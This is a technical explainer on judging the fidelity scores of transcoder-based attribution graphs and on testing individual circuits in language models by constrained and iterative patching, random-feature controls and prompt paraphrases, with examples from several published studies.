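The scores use absolute values, so two large inputs that cancel out count as two large influences. Suppose a feature receives +9 and −9 from two other features and +2 from an error node. Features supply 18 of the 20 units of absolute weight, so the node's non-error share is 90%. But the two features' effects sum to zero, and the feature is active only because of the error. Errors can also cancel out. If the inputs are +10 from a feature and +9 and −9 from two error nodes, the non-error share is only 36%, although the errors have no net effect.

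Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. This changes the shares to 82% and 53%, which reduces the problem in both examples but doesn't solve it. It also ignores inhibition altogether. A researcher can check for cancellation by adding up the signed inputs to the most influential nodes, separately for features and errors.

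The graph takes the attention patterns as given, but the scores count an edge that runs through them as fully explained. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to affect where the model attends. If so, the graph could score perfectly and still leave out that role.

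Average scores may not reflect this problem, depending on which test prompts are chosen. Zhuo and colleagues exclude prompts whose next token has already appeared in the text. This is a sensible way to avoid trivial predictions, but it also removes most cases where the model copies an earlier word, and copying depends heavily on attention.

A transcoder with no reconstruction error has error nodes of zero, so both scores are 1 even if it uses a different mechanism from the model's. The CLT trained on the XOR network would score 1 on both for a graph without the second step. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that using all of the model's own neurons as the graph's nodes also gives a perfect score. This graph leaves nothing out, but it would be very hard to interpret.

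Activating more features can also raise the replacement score. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, a JumpReLU transcoder had the highest reconstruction error of the four transcoder types (32%) but the second-highest replacement score (0.589). They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, against 360 or fewer for the others, which gave the graph more feature paths. Scores are therefore only comparable between transcoders with a similar L0 (the average number of active features per token).

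The scores count a feature as explained if it is in the graph, even if nobody knows what it represents or its label is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues describe mismatches between how people describe features and what the features respond to as another major source of error. In their study of addition, they at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

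Both scores come from the local replacement model, so they don't show what happens when the transcoders run without correction. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the two kinds of fidelity can move in opposite directions. They took transcoders for GPT2-small that had skip connections and trained them further to match the original model's predictions. The KL divergence of the uncorrected replacement improved, falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. The drop in the score is small, but one would have expected it to rise.

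Reconstruction error can also diverge from the replacement score. In the same tests, the two were closely related within each type of transcoder, but skip connections lowered the reconstruction error without a matching gain in the score. The researchers explain that a skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. Its whole output helps lower the reconstruction error, but only the part that came from earlier features raises the replacement score. So a researcher should run the uncorrected replacement on the prompt even when its graph scores well.

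### Judging one prompt's score

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track whether new transcoders are improving and to flag prompts that their method handles poorly, not as targets to optimise. They describe completeness as giving partial credit for accounting for most of the inputs to important nodes, whereas a high replacement score requires explanations that go all the way back to the tokens.

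No team appears to have published a cut-off score for flagging poor prompts. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when a large proportion of its influence starts at error nodes, but they do not specify how large. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits, and also give no figure.

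Most people will probably encounter these graphs on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate one without installing software. Users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the 2025 report. The thresholds in circuit-tracer's documentation, such as 80% of node influence, control how much of a graph to display and are not standards for whether to trust it. Users who see a graph's score on the site should first check whether it describes the full graph or the pruned one on the screen.

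Published averages are a weak substitute for a cut-off:

| Source | Model and transcoders | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, four types of CLT | 100 | 0.577 to 0.617 | 0.889 to 0.902 |
| Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | GPT2-small, skip PLTs before further training | 260 | 0.723 | not given |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT2-small and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs | not given | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

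The last row comes from *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training CLTs. The paper also shows a graph for a single prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is', with a replacement score of 0.77. That is close to the library's average, but it's unclear whether it is typical, because the averages come without any measure of spread. A prompt scoring 0.45 might be among the worst 1% for one set of transcoders and ordinary for another. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published the distribution of either score over many prompts.

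The rows are not comparable with one another either, because the models, the prompts and the number of active features all differ. The treatment of the first token can also matter. GPT2-small's large first-token vectors distorted the scores, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put an end-of-text marker before every prompt and left it out of the attribution. The graphs can also have different kinds of nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) calculates completeness and replacement for graphs whose nodes are SAE features averaged over a whole conversation turn. A score of 0.7 for such a graph means something quite different from 0.7 for one with a node for each feature and token.

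The best available standard is one that a researcher builds for the transcoders in use. The researcher computes both scores on a few hundred ordinary prompts of similar length and type, with the same pruning, node limit and choice of output tokens, and can then report the scores for the prompt under study as percentiles. With 300 graphs at about four minutes each, as in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, this would take about 20 hours. A sample of 50 would take just over three hours and would still show whether a score of 0.45 is unusual.

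When a score is low, a researcher can use the influence values to find which errors contribute most. The influences of the error nodes sum to one minus the replacement score. In the small graph, the error node feeding F accounts for 0.4 of the missing 0.6, so improving the reconstruction there would help more than removing the error that feeds the logit directly. In a real graph, a researcher can sort the error nodes by influence and compare the top few with the map of reconstruction errors. A 15% error on the main path may matter more than a 70% error at a node with almost no influence. If one token accounts for most of the missing influence, the rest of the graph may still be usable, and the researcher can limit the circuit to the steps that don't depend on that token.

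## Testing one prompt's circuit by intervention

Researchers test whether the original model takes the steps in a circuit by changing a group of features inside that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They need this test because neither a low reconstruction error nor high graph scores can show that the model takes those steps. Ameisen and colleagues use *mechanistic faithfulness* to mean how closely the changes match the predictions.

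### Constrained patching

Anthropic's 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the prompt's attribution graph, features for the word "Digital" excite "say D_" features, which promote an acronym with D in the right place. "Analytics" and "Group" have similar paths, and all three lead to a "say DAG" feature and the output. If the graph is right, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken "say D_" and the DAG logit but have little effect on "say _A".

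Ameisen and colleagues test such predictions with *constrained patching*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ and the feature activations.
2. Choose a group of features and a steering factor $M$, which multiplies their activations.
3. Choose a range of layers, and fix each MLP output in that range at its recorded value plus the change in what the features write there. For one feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $d^{\ell}$ for layer $\ell$, this is

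$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\,a\,d^{\ell}$$

4. Run the rest of the original model with the recorded attention patterns, and compare the later features and the output with the graph's prediction.

A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a factor of −1 subtracts it twice. The patch covers several layers because a CLT feature writes to many layers, and an edge in the graph sums those contributions.

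Adding a feature's decoder vectors at each layer of a normal run could count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the real layer 3 produces its vector in response to layer 2's. If a researcher adds both vectors, layer 3 produces a vector of length 1 in response to the first and the researcher adds another, for a total length of 2. Constrained patching avoids this because the MLP outputs inside the range can't change in response to the added vectors.

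At a factor of −1, suppressing the features for each word weakened the matching "say" features. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected. But suppressing "say _A" at −1 had only a minor effect on the DAG logit. A larger effect appeared only at −5, which subtracts the feature's contribution six times. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the "say _A" group having only one feature, while the "say D_" group has six.

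The graph also predicts how the effect should depend on the range of layers. The "Analytics" features act mostly through "say" features in layers 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the range extends towards layer 13, then shrink once the range includes the "say" features, because they can no longer respond.

The patch has to go into the original model. *DifFRACT*, which repeats this kind of test on an image generator, points out that the effects of a patch in the local replacement model would match the graph by definition, since the graph comes from that model.

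### Iterative patching

Constrained patching misses knock-on effects inside its range of layers. *Iterative patching* includes them by recomputing the features that read from those layers. At the end of the range, the researcher puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model.

However, the transcoder computes these knock-on effects, and each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. If the transcoder overstates the response to a change by 20% at each of five layers, the final change is about 2.5 times too large ($1.2^5 \approx 2.5$). The patch can also wrongly activate features that were inactive on the original prompt, and their outputs then affect every later layer.

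A mismatch after iterative patching could mean that the graph is wrong or that errors have accumulated. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a particular edge because it makes a more precise change.

### Which effects are a real test

Some of the agreement between a patch and the graph is almost automatic, because constrained patching changes the same decoder vectors used to calculate the edges and holds the same attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say direct edges are "nearly forced" to be confirmed, and are guaranteed to be when the patching range ends at the layer where the second feature reads.

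If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then suppressing A will weaken B almost regardless of what the original model does. A better test is whether C and the output also change. So in the acronym graph, the fall in "say D_" after suppressing "Digital" is weak evidence, and the fall in the DAG logit is better evidence.

Even a change in the logit needs careful interpretation, because each word's features also have a direct edge to the logit. Suppose the graph attributes 1.0 of the DAG logit to the direct edge from "Digital" and 2.0 to paths through later features. If removing the "Digital" features lowers the logit by only 1.1, the test has confirmed little more than the direct edge. A researcher should subtract the direct effect given by the graph and check whether the remainder is about as large as predicted.

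### Choosing the strength and the layers

How researchers choose a test's settings can also make it easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering factors as somewhat ad hoc. They often needed negative factors to change the output noticeably, and they suspect their patches only partly capture the mechanisms. They typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect.

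Suppose an irrelevant group of features has a 5% chance of appearing to work at any one range. If a researcher tries 17 ranges with independent results, the chance that the group appears to work at one or more of them is $1 - 0.95^{17} \approx 58\%$. Overlapping ranges give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

Running the same search for steering strength on random features shows how much of an effect comes from the search. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, included such controls in 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT. They used pairs of prompts, such as questions about the capitals of two states. In one prompt of each pair, they suppressed the features for its state, amplified those for the other state, and checked whether the model named the other state's capital.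 The random sets had as many features in each layer as the sets they were compared with, and the researchers searched for their best steering strength too.

| Question | Switched to the intended answer, labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
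| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features did much better on every question. But in three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A fall in the DAG logit is therefore weak evidence for the acronym circuit unless random features cause a smaller fall. Replacing the "Digital" features with those for a word such as "Regional" and checking whether the model writes "RAG" would be a more convincing test.

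Birardi and Paulo let the model recompute its attention during these interventions. This is a harder test than one with fixed attention patterns, and they think it explains part of the failure rate. Their success rates also count the best result from several combinations of features and strengths for each pair. A researcher testing one circuit can avoid this selection by first fixing the factor and the range on other prompts.

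### What the averages show

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. They then compared these changes with the removed feature's influence on each later feature, taken from the influence matrix described earlier. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.72.

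That is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the important features. But the test used absolute values, because influence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether features excited or inhibited each other as predicted. It also used a fixed range, from each feature's own layer to two layers later, which the researchers call arbitrary.

0.72 is an average, like a fidelity score, so it doesn't show how well the graph for a new prompt would do. The paper includes scatter plots for only three individual prompts.

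In another test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, these had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine of 0.8 would give an error of $2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.4$, so the replacement's response was roughly what one would see if it had the right size but pointed about 37 degrees away from the original's.

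The match worsened with depth. The direction drifted gradually, but errors in size could become very large, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation factors fixed. Results for PLTs were similar, though the error was lower one layer later and accumulated slightly faster after that. A graph is therefore a better guide to which nearby features will respond than to how much the output will change many layers later.

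In the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts at "sport" and another at the name. Suppressing the features on either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had much less effect on the features on the other path, which supports the claim that the paths run in parallel.

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Both results fit the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the size. The second counts against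 the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

Reports of such tests are more useful when they include the result for the worst graph. Der and colleagues did this for SAE features on 300 conversations, checking the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. The effect's sign matched the edge's sign nearly 100% of the time on average and at least 95% of the time in every graph. However, strong edges are probably the easiest to confirm, and the correlation between edge weights and effects fell as conversations got longer.

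### Features that switch on after a patch

A patch can also activate features that were inactive on the prompt, which an ordinary graph doesn't show. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens on the small Pythia models with TopK SAEs, where a small change can push one feature out and let another in. Across five pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers, removing one feature changed the next SAE's selection of features in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for at least about three-quarters of the squared change in activations.

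The effect is probably weaker in most transcoders. Most of these SAEs keep 16 features per token, so removing one is a larger change than removing one of the 88 in the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model. With a ReLU SAE, which has no cutoff above zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. But JumpReLU transcoders have a cutoff above zero, so their features can also jump when an input changes slightly.

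Li then repeated the selection step using the changes that the graph predicted. On one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But it made predictions of the model's output worse on a test of subject-verb agreement, because the features that entered and left implied a larger change than the model made. So unexpected features are only weak evidence against the circuit if the patch that activates them has the predicted effect on the output. A researcher should still list them, since they could also be a real response that dampens the patch.

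### A second transcoder on the same prompt

Another check is to trace the same prompt with a different transcoder. The team that built the XOR network did this for the MIT License passage that Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce "sell". One promotes forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in general. The present-tense group takes input from the earlier verbs in the list. The "sell" group takes input from features that respond to "and/or" and to the context of a software licence, and directly from tokens specific to this licence. The team thinks the prediction comes mostly from general grammar, with a small correction from memorisation.

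The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that fires on the commas in this particular list. These connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. This looks like pure memorisation, with no general grammar.

The team's tests on other prompts, described earlier, showed that the present-tense features are not specific to the licence. But the features missed nearly half of the verb lists, so "lists of present-tense verbs" is too broad a description. Steering the features changed "sell" to "selling" on the real licence. It also worked on an invented licence with a similar list, shifting the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "licensing".

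These tests don't settle which graph is right. The team steered two features, in layers 22 and 25 of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. Features this late act on the output almost directly, so steering them comes close to guaranteeing an effect. The test with the invented licence shows that the model can use these features on new text, but the model might still recite the real licence from memory.

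The team acknowledges that either transcoder could be right. The model might recite the licence with a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT is correct and the PLT's intermediate steps are spurious. A commenter suggested that the CLT might have missed just one feature on this prompt. The team replied that the training loss favours CLTs that miss such features, and that this was its point.

The team also proposes a more direct test, which is to block the information that one layer passes to the next, but does not report running it on the licence. The prediction should stay the same if later layers only maintain a feature that an early layer computed, and change if they transform an intermediate result.

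If two transcoders give similar graphs for a prompt, that is some evidence the graphs are right, but both could share the same errors because they are trained to be sparse and learn from the same model's activations. If the graphs disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, which a researcher using only one transcoder might not notice.

### Paraphrases and contrast pairs

A researcher can also change the prompt. A *paraphrase* keeps the details the circuit is supposed to depend on, so the mechanism should persist. A *contrast pair* is two prompts that differ in one relevant detail, so a specific part of the mechanism should change. For the acronym prompt, adding "new" before "National" should leave the path from "Digital" intact. Changing "Digital" to "Regional" should replace the "say D_" features with ones that promote an R, while the "Analytics" and "Group" paths should remain.

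Rewording a prompt can also show what a feature does. Birardi and Paulo ran each feature in a graph on four or five short prompts with a similar structure. In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature at layer 20 is strongest on "is", so it could be a detector for that word. On the other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", just before "capital" or a phrase containing it, so they concluded that it promotes "capital" as an upcoming word. They varied the original prompt but didn't try to disprove the explanation. They leave that to future work with near-miss prompts, which differ only in a concept that the model might confuse.

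The comparison should use groups of features with the same role, not individual features. The twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" shared no feature, so a path can persist even if every feature on it has changed.

Graphs also change a lot after trivial edits. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word, such as "please", "banana" or an insult, to the end of each question and recomputed the graphs for three open models with PLTs. They divided the features into quarters by how much their activations varied across the versions. Activations changed by 41% on average even in the most stable quarter, and by 202% in the least stable. Some gap is guaranteed because the quarters were chosen by this variation. The features' influence on the output, which was not used to choose the quarters, differed much less between them, changing by 40%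 in the most stable quarter and 49% in the least stable.

Some of these changes come from the added word itself, since "banana" activates its own features. Adding a random word also made the questions harder for some models, cutting Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 24% to 16%. A difference between two graphs alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism. A researcher needs to compare it with the differences between several harmless rewordings, using only versions that the model still answers the same way.

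The transcoder's fidelity can also vary between versions. Shimgekar and colleagues report that the replacement models' accuracy stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the originals' in every condition. But accuracy doesn't show whether the two models gave the same answers, and 4.7 points is a large gap when Gemma 2 2B answers only 16% to 24% of questions correctly. If a group of features disappears in one version, the researcher should check the reconstruction error on the tokens where the group was active. If the error is high, the transcoder may have missed a step that the model still takes.

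If the error is low and the path is still missing, the model may use a different circuit for the new wording. Franco and colleagues found that wording or name order can change a circuit even within a single task. Patching can still support the circuit on the original prompt, but the researcher shouldn't claim that the model uses it for the task in general.
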